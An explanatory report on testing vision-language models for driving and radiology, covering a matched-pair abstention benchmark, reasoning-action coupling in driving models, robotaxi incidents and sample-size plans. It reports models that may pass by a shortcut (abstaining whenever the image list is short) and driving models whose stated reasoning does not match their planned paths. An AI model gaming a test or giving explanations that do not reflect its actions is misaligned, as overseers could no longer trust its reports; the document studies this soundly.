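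- *Strong semantic accuracy* is the share of full versions answered correctly.
- *Weak abstention accuracy* is the share of reduced versions on which the model abstains.
- *Matched-pair success* is the share of pairs where it does both.
- The *unsupported commitment rate* is the share of reduced versions that it answers anyway.
- The *unnecessary abstention rate* is the share of full versions on which it abstains.
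- *Joint answer-grounding success* is the share of pairs where the model succeeds on both versions and also draws a correct box around every object or region the answer requires.

A box counts as correct if its overlap with the reference box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. Suppose the reference box around the pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the model draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The overlap is 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and the combined area is 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so the ratio is 0.6 and the box passes. If the box is 15 pixels too far to the right, the ratio is 2,500 ÷ 5,500, or about 0.45, and the box fails. Most questions in the test require two boxes, and both must pass for the pair to count as correct.

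### Results before training

The main test has 2,830 pairs from 38 scenes. The team ran five open models on it without any special training.

| Model | Full version right | Abstained on reduced version | Both | Both, with all boxes right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 67.31% | 69.47% | 44.35% | 21.55% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.81% | 49.26% | 17.42% | 7.49% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 55.44% | 44.06% | 13.71% | 0.04% |
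| Molmo2-ER | 53.64% | 41.02% | 14.13% | 0.00% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 39.47% | 29.33% | 8.62% | 0.00% |

Gemma did best throughout. It would score 67.31% on a benchmark that asked only the full versions, but it both answered the full version correctly and abstained when it should have on only 44.35% of pairs. For comparison, the team used the hidden annotations to apply two simple rules to most of the dataset. Each rule gave the correct answer if the objects in question were visible and abstained otherwise. The rules succeeded on 37% and 44% of pairs, so Gemma did no better than a check for visible objects could if it were given the correct answers.

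The zeros in the last column should be read more cautiously. InternVL3.5, Molmo2-ER and LLaVA-OneVision usually reported correctly whether an object was present, but fewer than 1% of their boxes were in the right place. So many misses could come from a different convention for writing coordinates as easily as from an inability to find a car. The boxes are also weak evidence of what the answers depended on, because the team asked for them in separate queries. Matched-pair success is closer to a test of grounding, since the visual evidence changes within each pair.

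The models had the most trouble with motion questions. Qwen3-VL answered 83.2% of the full versions correctly but succeeded on only 1.1% of the pairs, because it almost never abstained when the evidence of movement was missing. Gemma abstained on 44.7% of the reduced motion questions, and the other four models on fewer than 5%. Some of their answers may have been reasonable guesses, since a pedestrian in mid-stride is probably walking and a car in a parking bay probably isn't moving, but DriveAnswer counts any such answer as unsupported. A reviewer who checked 120 pairs, 20 of each kind, agreed in 117 cases that the reduced version was insufficient, so the rule seems fair for most pairs.

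When Gemma received no images at all, it abstained on 2,884 of 2,991 full versions and on 99.4% of the reduced ones. Abstaining was one of the permitted answers. Many models in the medical tests, by contrast, confidently described missing scans. Partial evidence was evidently harder for Gemma to judge than none, since it answered 30.4% of the questions it should have left open when some of the images were present.

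### What training changes

Nguyen and colleagues then trained Gemma and Qwen3-VL on about 13,000 pairs from other scenes, using three methods. The simplest trained the models to answer the full version correctly and abstain on the reduced one. The second added practice in drawing boxes. The third also rewarded a model for making the right answer more likely, and abstention less likely, in the full version than in the reduced one.

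| Model and training | Both versions right | Answered reduced version anyway | Both, with all boxes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, untrained | 44.35% | 30.42% | 21.55% |
| Gemma, answers and abstention | 81.20% | 0.42% | 42.79% |
| Gemma, with boxes | 82.05% | 0.64% | 62.37% |
| Gemma, with boxes and comparison | 82.44% | 0.60% | 63.29% |
| Qwen3-VL, untrained | 17.42% | 50.74% | 7.49% |
| Qwen3-VL, answers and abstention | 82.86% | 1.70% | 39.01% |
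| Qwen3-VL, with boxes | 81.70% | 1.48% | 62.26% |
| Qwen3-VL, with boxes and comparison | 82.08% | 1.80% | 62.83% |

Training on answers and abstention produced nearly all the improvement in matched-pair success. Training on boxes improved the boxes but hardly affected the answers. The final addition made no reliable difference to either.

These gains are large, but the models may have learned a shortcut. Each question comes with a list of the camera and time of every image, and reduced motion questions lack the sequence of moments that the full versions have. A model could therefore learn to abstain whenever the list is short, without judging what the images show. After training, both models abstained on between 99.7% and 100% of the reduced motion questions, as they would if they followed this rule. The team ran its control without images only on the untrained Gemma. Running it on the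 trained models would show whether they can still distinguish the two versions using only the list. Another test would be to add images from unhelpful moments to the reduced version, so that both versions have the same number.

The risk is clearest in questions about whether another camera can make an object identifiable. Nguyen and colleagues accept a pair of these questions only if the added view makes the object identifiable, so the full version always supports the same conclusion. A model can therefore answer correctly just by telling the two versions apart. Both trained models scored 100% on the full versions, but Gemma drew all the required boxes in at most 21% of these pairs.

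Training helped less on questions that require more than telling the versions apart. On questions about how an object relates to the road layout, such as a lane or crossing, the fully trained Gemma's accuracy on the full versions fell from 54.6% before training to 49.2%. On questions about how two objects move relative to each other, it rose from 49.1% to 57.8%. The training and test scenes come from the same two cities and the same cameras, and the questions are built from the same templates, so performance elsewhere could be lower.

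A separate set of 161 test questions asks whether the car should proceed, slow or stop. Fixed rules, such as stopping distances, determine the correct action from frames before and after the moment in question, so a model judges the scene partly in hindsight. Four of the five untrained models never abstained on the reduced versions of these questions, and the fifth abstained on 2.5%. After training on a set that included such questions, Qwen3-VL abstained on every reduced version and chose the correct action for up to 76.4% of the full versions. Always answering "slow" would have scored 77.0%, because it is the correct answer to 124 of the 161 questions.

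## From answers to vehicle behaviour on the road

A wrong answer about a street scene matters on the road only if it changes what the car does. Whether it does depends on the role the developer has given the language-trained model. The model can advise a conventional planner, for example by recommending that the car slow down. It can run alongside a faster system that handles steering and braking. Or it can output the car's path directly, which makes it a vision-language-action (VLA) model.

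### Where the language model sits

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, describes its driving system in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). A fast component combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), while a slower "Driving VLM", trained using Google's Gemini, interprets rare scenes from camera images. A third component uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's path. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning on a road where the lanes are still clear. A system that only looked for free space would drive past, but the VLM can contribute a signal to turn around.

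These models are too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to imitate them. Separate onboard software checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that the company keeps VLMs away from direct control because they are too slow and lack spatial awareness on their own. They can also misread a scene. ASCII.jp's *Teslaの「カメラ単体」を否定する理由 Waymoが明かした自動運転の壁と自社製プロセッサー* (2026) describes an example from a Waymo talk, in which software mistook a red balloon in front of a traffic light for a red light. Gemini apparently couldn't tell the difference either.

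Passengers in some Waymo cars can now talk to Gemini too, but that is a separate product. According to *Waymo's self-driving cars get Gemini integration* (Gangwar, 2026), the assistant can pass on a request to pull over but can't control the car's movement or routing, and it receives no real-time driving data.

The chipmaker NVIDIA offers a family of VLA models called Alpamayo. The first has 10 billion parameters and produces a path and an explanation from video. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA unveils Alpamayo family to advance safe, reasoning-based autonomous driving* describes such models as teachers for smaller ones rather than software to run directly in cars. Alpamayo 2 Super, the subject of Flaherty's *Enhanced VLA model to support robotaxi development*, has 32 billion parameters. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (November 2026) covers how to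 fit reasoning models within a car's limits on computing power and response time.

A vehicle may not follow the path its VLA outputs. NVIDIA's driving software pairs the network that contains Alpamayo with a second, safety-certified system for perception and planning. The Swedish truck company Einride will first run Alpamayo in "shadow mode", comparing its decisions with those of the existing software and a human driver without letting it control the truck. CNA's *Einride expands Nvidia partnership to deploy AI reasoning model for self-driving trucks* reports that a live road evaluation is planned for the second half of 2027.

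Tesla and the British company Wayve are developing end-to-end networks, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Such a network may or may not include a language model, since it can learn to steer from video alone. Wayve tested a VLA research model, LINGO-2, on public roads in 2024. In China, Li Auto announced in 2024 that it would pair a fast end-to-end network with a slower VLM, and Li Auto and XPeng have since announced VLA models for production cars. These announcements reveal little about how much the language-trained part affects the car's path.

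Waymo told Axios that purely end-to-end systems don't meet its safety standard at the scale it operates. Waymo has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and it differs less from its rivals than the statement suggests. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points out that Waymo also trains its foundation model end to end. Waymo's separate check on each path may be the more important difference.

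### Whether the path follows the stated reason

A VLA that explains its driving seems to offer a way to check it. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested whether the path depends on the explanation in four models: AutoVLA, ORION and two versions of Alpamayo. They used 799 recorded scenes from DriveLM and 349 from an NVIDIA dataset. The test works as follows:

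1. The model writes its reasoning for a scene and produces a path.
2. The team edits the reasoning, for example by changing "nudge left" to "nudge right", and has the model produce a new path from the same images.
3. They measure the average distance between the two paths.
4. They subtract the distance that results from a paraphrase with the same meaning, because any change of wording can shift the path a little.

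The table gives the remaining effect as a share of how far the path moves when the team blanks the camera images. The last column shows how often, with unedited reasoning, the path ended on the side (left or right) given in the model's text.

| Model | Reasoning deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision from another scene | Stated side followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA (DriveLM) | 19.0% | 8.3% | 0.5% | 187 of 202 |
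| ORION (DriveLM) | 7.4% | −0.7% | 0.9% | Too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1 (NVIDIA data) | 6.8% | 14.9% | 2.2% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 (NVIDIA data) | 0.2% | 19.5% | 14.5% | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's path matched its written decision 93% of the time, but the path changed less when the team rewrote that decision than when they deleted the reasoning. The path therefore depends little on what the text means. One possible explanation is that AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which could determine both the text and the path. ORION's planner receives an internal vector instead of the written text, so its weak response to changes in the text is less surprising.

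Alpamayo-1.5 shows nearly the reverse. Its path changes when its decisions are rewritten, but it ended on the stated side slightly less than half the time. This may be because the model responds mainly to decisions about speed, which the rewrites also changed, for example from stopping to continuing.

The coin-toss result may also exaggerate the mismatch. Manalu and colleagues classified each path as left or right by its last point, and their published Alpamayo examples involve small nudges around obstacles. A car that steers around a stopped truck and returns to its lane ends on neither side. Whatever the cause, the median endpoints of Alpamayo-1.5's "left" and "right" paths were 1 cm apart, compared with 7 m for AutoVLA on DriveLM.

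The team concludes that reasoning and driving are weakly coupled. But blanking every camera is an extreme comparison, so even a correctly executed nudge would look small beside it. A weak response to false text can also be good driving. If someone rewrites the reasoning to say the road is clear while a pedestrian is in view, the car should ignore the text. The results are therefore evidence against using the explanation to check the driving, but they don't show that the driving is bad.

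In a second experiment, the team erased from the camera images the object a model had given as its reason, then ran the model again. None of the new explanations treated the erased object as still present, which is good evidence that the explanations depend on the images. Frontier models did worse when Gurram erased polyps from colonoscopy images, although those models had to answer a question about the polyp. But the driving model's planned path didn't always match its new explanation. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5 planned to nudge right around a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but it produced nearly the same path as before.

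Developers have tried to reduce such mismatches through training. *Commit2Drive* (2026) lists several methods that reward agreement between reasoning and action, including the one published for Alpamayo-R1. Manalu and colleagues say the R1 model they tested had only supervised training, whereas Alpamayo-1.5 also went through reinforcement learning. If that stage included the reward for agreement, the effect was mixed. Alpamayo-1.5 responded more consistently than R1 to edited reasoning, but it did not follow its stated direction more often.

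*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) instead proposes a monitor that checks, while the car drives, whether its behaviour matches what the model said. The monitor has to turn a statement about the scene, such as "yield to the pedestrian", into something it can measure on a list of coordinates. Even a perfect match wouldn't show that the model read the scene correctly, since it could mistake a balloon for a red light, announce a stop and then stop as announced.

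### Recorded drives and closed-loop driving

These experiments are open-loop tests. The model proposes a path for a recorded scene, but no car follows it, and the recording stays the same whatever the model proposes. In closed-loop testing, in a simulator or on a road, the car follows the proposed path, and the model then has to work from the view at the car's new position.

Suppose a model steers a car 5 cm too far to the right every half-second. In an open-loop test, the recording puts the car back in its lane each time, so the error never exceeds 5 cm. In a closed loop, if the model doesn't correct itself, the error grows to a metre in ten seconds, enough to take a 1.9 m wide car from the middle of a 3.5 m lane over the line. Other road users also react to what the car does. Waymo compares open-loop simulation to stepping into a video replay, where the surrounding traffic doesn't react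 to the car.

Question-and-answer benchmarks are a step further from driving because they don't require a path at all. To find out whether their scores predict closed-loop driving, researchers would have to test a range of models on both and compare the rankings. The evidence so far is mostly indirect. In *Drive by Hindsight and Foresight* (Chen, Jia and Zhong, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter model answered 79.1% of multiple-choice questions correctly on one driving benchmark, DriveLMM-o1. On another, which tests whether models can locate objects and predict their positions up to three seconds later, its average success rate was 3.9 out of 100, the best of the open models compared. The team had trained the model for only the first benchmark, which probably explains part of the gap. A planner needs both abilities, and a high score on the first benchmark doesn't show that a model has the second.

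Manalu and colleagues also summarise a driving study in which Song and co-workers (a different team from the one behind the medical hallucination check) trained models with and without written reasoning, images, and background information in text. Planning could remain strong without the reasoning or the images, but it got worse without the text. This resembles the text-only controls in medicine. If the text includes the car's recent motion, for instance, a model can infer much of the answer from it in ordinary traffic.

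Some of these models have closed-loop results. ORION's developers reported in 2025 that it completed 54.6% of the routes in Bench2Drive, a simulator benchmark, well ahead of earlier systems. Reversing its stated decision hardly affects its path in recorded scenes, so its skill in the simulator probably doesn't come from the sentences it writes. Leiphone, a Chinese technology site, reported in November 2026 that Alpamayo 2 Edge, NVIDIA's model for use in vehicles, had improved its closed-loop performance by 48.9%. A relative gain doesn't show how often the model still fails.

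### Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

In two older incidents, a system detected a person and still did the wrong thing. Neither system is known to have used a VLM.

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Whenever the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it failed to recognise that she was crossing. Once it did recognise the danger, it held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in to avoid reacting to false alarms. The safety driver, who was there to intervene if the system failed, was looking away from the road.

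In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, then owned by General Motors. The robotaxi braked but hit her. Its software misjudged the collision as a side impact, didn't recognise that a person was underneath the car, and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m). Pulling over would have been reasonable after a minor side impact, but it was the wrong decision here because the software had misperceived what happened.

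### Waymo and stopped school buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Waymo cars that had passed such buses. NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), covers 3,067 vehicles and traces the fault to an August 2025 software release that changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. After stopping or while slowing for a bus, a car could infer that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and drive on to get out of the way. Perception seems to have worked, since the car had recognised a reason to stop. The prediction was wrong, and the car then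 prioritised clearing the way over waiting. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

The filing describes the car as having "reasoned" that it should proceed, which could suggest a language model, but it doesn't mention one. A VLM could still have been involved, because Waymo derives its onboard software from a large model that includes one.

Waymo installed the corrected software in all affected cars by 17 November 2025, but incidents continued. The Austin school district had documented 19 by early December. *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures* (Wessling, 2025) reports that five of them happened after Waymo said it had updated the software.

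One incident the following month had a different immediate cause. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus on 12 January and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker, who was in Michigan, answered No, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

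In this case the car stopped and asked when it was uncertain, much as one would want a VLM to do. A human then gave the wrong answer, and nothing on board overrode it. The question's resemblance to a benchmark item doesn't show that a VLM wrote it, because ordinary software can also send a fixed question when its confidence is low. The NTSB hasn't yet determined the probable cause.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the recall fixed the fault. Most of the incidents it is examining happened after the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo responded that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, though a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited.

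In January 2026, a Waymo car struck and injured a child near a school in Santa Monica, and NHTSA opened an investigation. The published summary doesn't establish whether the car detected the child too late, mispredicted the child's movement or chose the wrong speed. That spring, Waymo recalled 3,791 systems because the cars might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. The slowing suggests that the cars had detected something, so the error may lie in judging the water's depth or in deciding to continue. According to NHTSA, Waymo restricted where and when its cars drive in bad weather and updated their maps while it worked on a permanent remedy.

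### US investigations of Tesla

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a driver-assistance system, so the driver must watch the road and step in when it makes a mistake. A misread scene leads to a crash only if the driver also fails to correct the mistake in time. Similarly, a radiologist can still correct a draft report.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation covering 2.88 million Teslas after 58 reports of traffic violations, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. A Xinhua report republished by Sina as *美国将调查近290万辆"完全自动驾驶"特斯拉汽车* (2026) describes six crashes in which Teslas using Full Self-Driving entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. Some owners complained that the software didn't identify the traffic light correctly, which would be a perception error. Others said the car didn't come to a complete stop at a red light, which could be a perception or a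 decision error.

A second investigation, by NHTSA, is examining whether Tesla's software detects when glare, dust or other conditions have reduced the cameras' visibility, and whether it then warns the driver. In March 2026 the agency upgraded this to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million cars, following nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. DriveAnswer similarly examines whether a system can detect that it lacks the evidence it needs.

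Individual crashes are harder to interpret. In October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of a California freeway and hit a parked police car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, but investigators haven't confirmed that the system was active. In a different crash, which was fatal, the NTSB found that the driver had overridden the system (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*).

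NHTSA is also considering a petition alleging that Tesla robotaxis sped in school zones. UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* describes the evidence as three videos and four listed incidents, with no crashes. If the cars did speed, they may have missed a sign, failed to detect that the zone was active, or exceeded a limit they had read correctly.

No known public investigation has traced a crash or traffic violation to a VLM at Tesla, Waymo or any other company. This is only weak evidence that VLMs are safe in cars, because recall filings describe what the car did and rarely identify the model responsible. A VLM's error could be recorded only as a car that drove on when it should have waited.

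### Crash rates and repeated failures in one kind of scene

Waymo reports that its cars had driven more than 170 million miles without a human driver by December 2025. Compared with an average human driver over the same distance in the same cities, they had 82% to 92% fewer crashes in three categories: those causing any injury, those causing serious injury or worse, and those setting off an airbag. When it announced the school bus recall, the company also cited twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). These are company figures, but the comparison within the same cities makes them more informative than one with a national average. Tesla's figures for supervised driving are less useful here because they measure the software and an attentive driver together.

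A low average can hide a serious weakness, as aggregate accuracy does on a benchmark. Suppose human drivers have 5 crashes per million miles, 0.05 of them near school buses. A fleet has 80% fewer crashes everywhere else but *ten times* as many near school buses. Its total is

0.2 × 4.95 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.99 + 0.50 = 1.49

crashes per million miles. That is still 70% below the human rate, so the average would give no hint of the problem.

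The real violations near school buses are even less visible in crash rates, because Waymo knows of no collisions caused by the fault that led to its recall. Counting violations per mile doesn't help much, because the rate seems negligible. The 12 citations fell within 51 days, and a fleet driving two million miles a week would cover about 14.6 million miles in that time, which gives one citation per 1.2 million miles.

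But most of those miles involve no stopped school bus. If a car met one every 10,000 miles (an assumed figure), the fleet would have had about 1,460 encounters, and roughly one in 120 would have led to a citation. The true failure rate would be higher, since not every violation leads to a citation. A comparison with human drivers would need the same rate for them, and they may not do well either, since five other vehicles passed the bus in Austin on 12 January.

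## A test plan for deciding whether to rely on a system

Because a good average can hide rare but serious failures, a test plan should start from the errors that would do the most harm in one particular use. A hospital, a developer or an independent assessor could follow this sequence:

1. State the use and its limits.
2. List the critical content by harm, with a tolerable error rate for each item.
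3. Build a private test set.
4. Write down the pass marks and the number of cases.
5. Run the text-only, constant-answer and missing-image controls.
6. Change the image while keeping the text fixed.
7. Measure sensitivity for each critical item, and count the false alarms.
8. Test whether the system abstains when it should.
9. Test the system together with the person who will use it.

The cheap tests come first, so that a system that ignores the image fails before any radiologist spends time on it.

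### What a hospital has to decide first

Suppose a hospital wants a VLM to draft reports on chest radiographs of adults in its emergency department and intensive care unit. The model receives the radiograph and the referring doctor's written request, and a radiologist checks and signs every draft. The hospital should put these details in the statement of use, along with the exclusions (children, for instance) and the exact model version, image size and prompt.

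Small changes to the prompt can greatly change how often a model answers. When Lotfinia and colleagues dropped the instruction to answer in a single word, Qwen3-VL-32B still answered all 452 questions about marked findings, but Gemma-4-26B answered only 54.2% of them. Mistral-Small-4-119B answered 0.2%, mostly because it started explaining and reached its 128-token limit before giving an answer.

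The hospital then ranks findings by what would happen if the radiologist signed a draft that missed them. A large pneumothorax can kill within minutes, while a small one usually leaves hours to act and a possible tumour leaves weeks. The doctors who act on the reports should make this list, because they know what harm each error would do.

The tolerable miss rate depends on how often people miss the same findings. In the reader study by Lotfinia and colleagues, two radiologists missed 14 and 10 of 100 findings that were present, so both would have failed a 1% limit. That limit makes sense only for findings radiologists hardly ever miss, such as a large pneumothorax. For subtle findings, the hospital should compare the system with radiologists who read the same images.

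Asadi and colleagues recommend a test set of private or regularly replaced questions, since public ones end up in the training data of later models. A hospital's archive is private, but if staff look for pneumothorax by listing patients who received a chest drain, many of the images will show the drain, and a model can use it as a shortcut instead of recognizing the pneumothorax. Staff should choose radiographs taken before the drain was inserted. Two radiologists should label each image independently, using a later CT scan if there is one.

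The hospital needs two samples of radiographs. The first is a consecutive series, which shows how many false alarms to expect in ordinary work but contains few critical findings. The second contains only radiographs with critical findings, so the hospital can measure how often the system misses them.

### How many cases a limit needs

Suppose a system misses none of *n* independent cases. The highest miss rate *u* that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that would produce no misses only 5% of the time:

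(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05

For 300 cases, u = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%, so the miss rate is probably below about 1%. A common shortcut, the rule of three, is to divide 3 by the number of cases.

Smaller samples make the estimate much less certain. With 5 misses in 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%. A system advertised as 95% sensitive on this evidence could therefore miss one finding in nine.

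The table lists how many positive cases the hospital needs to show that the miss rate is below a given limit, for each number of misses the plan allows.

| Misses allowed | Limit 10% | Limit 5% | Limit 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

A test that allows no misses needs the fewest cases, but it also rejects many good systems. A system with a true miss rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, would miss at least one of 299 cases about a quarter of the time. With 628 cases and two misses allowed, the same system would pass 97% of the time.

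A comparison with radiologists on the same images needs a different calculation. To have an 80% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that an equally good system is not worse by more than a chosen margin, the hospital needs roughly

n = 6.2 × d ÷ margin²

positive cases, where *d* is the share of cases that only one of the two gets right. If d is 10% and the margin is 5 percentage points, that is 6.2 × 0.10 ÷ 0.05², or about 250 cases.

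All these numbers hold only if the cases are independent, and three radiographs of the same collapsed lung are closer to one case than to three. In the main driving test by Nguyen and colleagues, 2,830 question pairs share 38 scenes. If a model got every pair right, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.11% if each pair counted as a case, but 7.6% if each scene did. The right bound would lie somewhere between, depending on how similar the questions within a scene are.

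### Separate limits for films, scanners and weather

A system can meet a limit on average but fail it on portable films. In the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues, covering the marked region changed 72.1% of Gemma-4-26B's correct answers on films taken from behind the patient, but only 21.0% on films taken from the front, which come mostly from portable machines and sicker patients. The two groups also had different mixes of findings, so the type of film may not be the cause. A hospital with an intensive care unit would still want to know about the difference.

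*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, on drug safety, notes that the rule of three also works for subgroups, but each subgroup needs its own cases. Two types of film and three makes of scanner give six groups, so a 1% limit in each requires 6 × 299 = 1,794 large pneumothoraces. If 4 in 1,000 radiographs show one, the hospital would have to search about 450,000, and more if some groups are rare.

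Few hospitals have that many cases. Those with fewer could pool cases with other hospitals, use the system only on films from fixed machines, or set a looser limit for each group. If a test of 59 cases in each of the six groups, only 354 in total, finds no misses, the miss rate is below 5% in every group and, if the groups are equally common in practice, below about 0.85% overall.

The confidence level depends on how the hospital will use the results. If it accepts the system only when all six groups pass, 95% for each is enough, since a system that exceeds the limit in one group has at most a 5% chance of passing in that group. If it will use the system in whichever groups pass, a system that is just over the limit everywhere has about a 26% chance of passing in at least one. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* describes a formula for zero events that works at other confidence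 levels. Dividing the 5% risk among the six groups raises the number of cases needed in each from 299 to 477.

### Fixing the pass marks

Without a pass mark fixed in advance, people can describe the same result as a success or a failure. On the questions that require the radiograph, Qwen3-VL-32B's balanced accuracy was 7.7 points higher than that of a model that received only the text. Lotfinia and colleagues found this difference statistically significant, but they also found the two models equivalent within a margin of 10 points. A developer could accurately quote the first finding and a critic the second. If the plan had required a gain of at least 15 points, Qwen3-VL-32B would have failed.

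The plan also has to specify how to count missing answers. The text-only model declined 251 of the 696 questions about report sentences, usually because it had no image to check. Its accuracy was 46.1% if the declined questions are excluded and 29.5% if they count as wrong.

The test record should include every attempt. A system that misses 1% of large pneumothoraces has a 5% chance of missing none in 299 cases. If a developer tests five such versions on fresh cases and reports only the best result, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%.

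These pass marks are one possible set for the hospital's draft reports:

| Test | Cases | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Image removed without notice | 299 different requests | No draft describes a radiograph |
| Other patients' radiographs, same requests | 200 per finding, half with the finding | Premium reliably above 50 points |
| Large pneumothorax | 628 | At most 2 missed |
| Small pneumothorax | About 250, also read by radiologists | Sensitivity at most 5 points below theirs |
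| Unusable radiographs | 93 | At most 1 normal report |
| Radiologists with drafts | About 125 findings the model missed | Catch rate at most 10 points below unaided |

### Running the tests on draft reports

In this use, the doctor's request could give the answer away. For example, "Check position of chest drain" points to a pneumothorax without any image. For the text-only control, testers therefore give the model the real requests without the radiographs and count how many findings it still reports. The model also has to beat a baseline that returns the standard template for a normal scan every time, which is right about most patients.

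For the missing-image test, the hospital should remove the image without telling the model, because GPT-5.1 behaved differently when Asadi and colleagues told it to guess. The hospital should also deliberately break the real connection between its programs, since the software may still indicate to the model that a scan is attached.

Each swap keeps the request but replaces the radiograph, once with one that shows the finding and once with one that doesn't. A reader then records whether each draft reports the finding. The two radiologists in the balanced reader study would have premiums of 72 and 64 points if they read replacement radiographs as well as the originals. The three VLMs that used the image had premiums of 22.7 to 30.9 points under poorer conditions. A pass mark of 50 is therefore demanding but well within human ability.

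To test abstention, the hospital collects radiographs that can't support a normal report, such as ones that cut off the top of a lung or show the wrong body part. It also has to limit how often the system abstains on good images. Otherwise a system could abstain on 200 of the 628 large pneumothoraces, miss 2 of the rest, and still pass.

Radiologists then read images in which the model missed a finding, once with the model's draft and once without it, several weeks apart. If the draft changes whether they catch the finding in 20% of cases, the formula above gives about 125 images for a margin of 10 points. A model that misses 1 finding in 100 would make 125 such errors only after about 12,500 positive cases, so the hospital may have to create errors by deleting true findings from drafts. The hospital should mix these images with many ordinary ones, so that errors stay as rare as they are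 in daily work.

### A driving case: the stopped school bus

Suppose a robotaxi company wants its cars' planner to use a VLM to detect whether a school bus ahead has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. A miss could send the car past children who are crossing. A false alarm could leave the car waiting behind a parked bus, which is usually only a nuisance. A model that always answers "yes" would never miss a signal, so the test set also needs plenty of buses that are parked or moving with their signals off, to show how often the model raises false alarms.

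Recorded drives contain pairs of frames in which the right answer changes but almost everything else stays the same, so nobody has to edit an image to create the test. For example, one frame can show a school bus with its stop arm out, and the other can show the same bus a few seconds earlier, before the arm came out. A model that recognises only "school bus" will give the same answer to both.

The company should count encounters with a bus rather than video frames, because 100 frames of one bus are hardly more informative than a few. It should include encounters in which a truck hides the side of the bus, where the car ought to hold back and request help. It should also test the people who answer these requests, with the video quality, delay and workload of an ordinary shift. In Austin, a remote worker gave the wrong answer when a Waymo car sent a question about a bus.

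Lastly, the company tests the whole car in a simulator and on a closed road, because the car can keep driving even when the model's answer is right, as the fault behind Waymo's recall showed.

If a car meets one stopped school bus every 10,000 miles, as assumed earlier, 299 encounters take about 3 million miles. A fleet that drives two million miles a week would cover that in about a week and a half. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 encounters, or about 15 weeks. But if only one encounter in 50 happens at night in the rain, 299 rainy-night encounters take about 150 million miles.

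### Why 275 million miles are not enough

For deaths, the numbers are far larger. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. In 2013, US roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the chance of a death in any one mile was

F = 1.09 ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.0000000109

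If each mile carries the same independent risk, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. As with the pneumothorax cases, the company needs this chance to be 5% or less for cars that are only as safe as people:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − F) ≈ 3.00 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

In Kalra and Paddock's example, 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the distance. At two million miles a week, it takes about two years and eight months, which is feasible. But the company will change the software many times in that period, and miles driven by an old version are weaker evidence about the new one.

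The 275 million miles is also a minimum, because it is enough only if there are no deaths. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have only about a 22% chance of driving that far without one. A fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles to provide enough data to estimate a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20%. It would need 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing that it is 20% safer than human drivers, which would take more than a century at two million miles a week.

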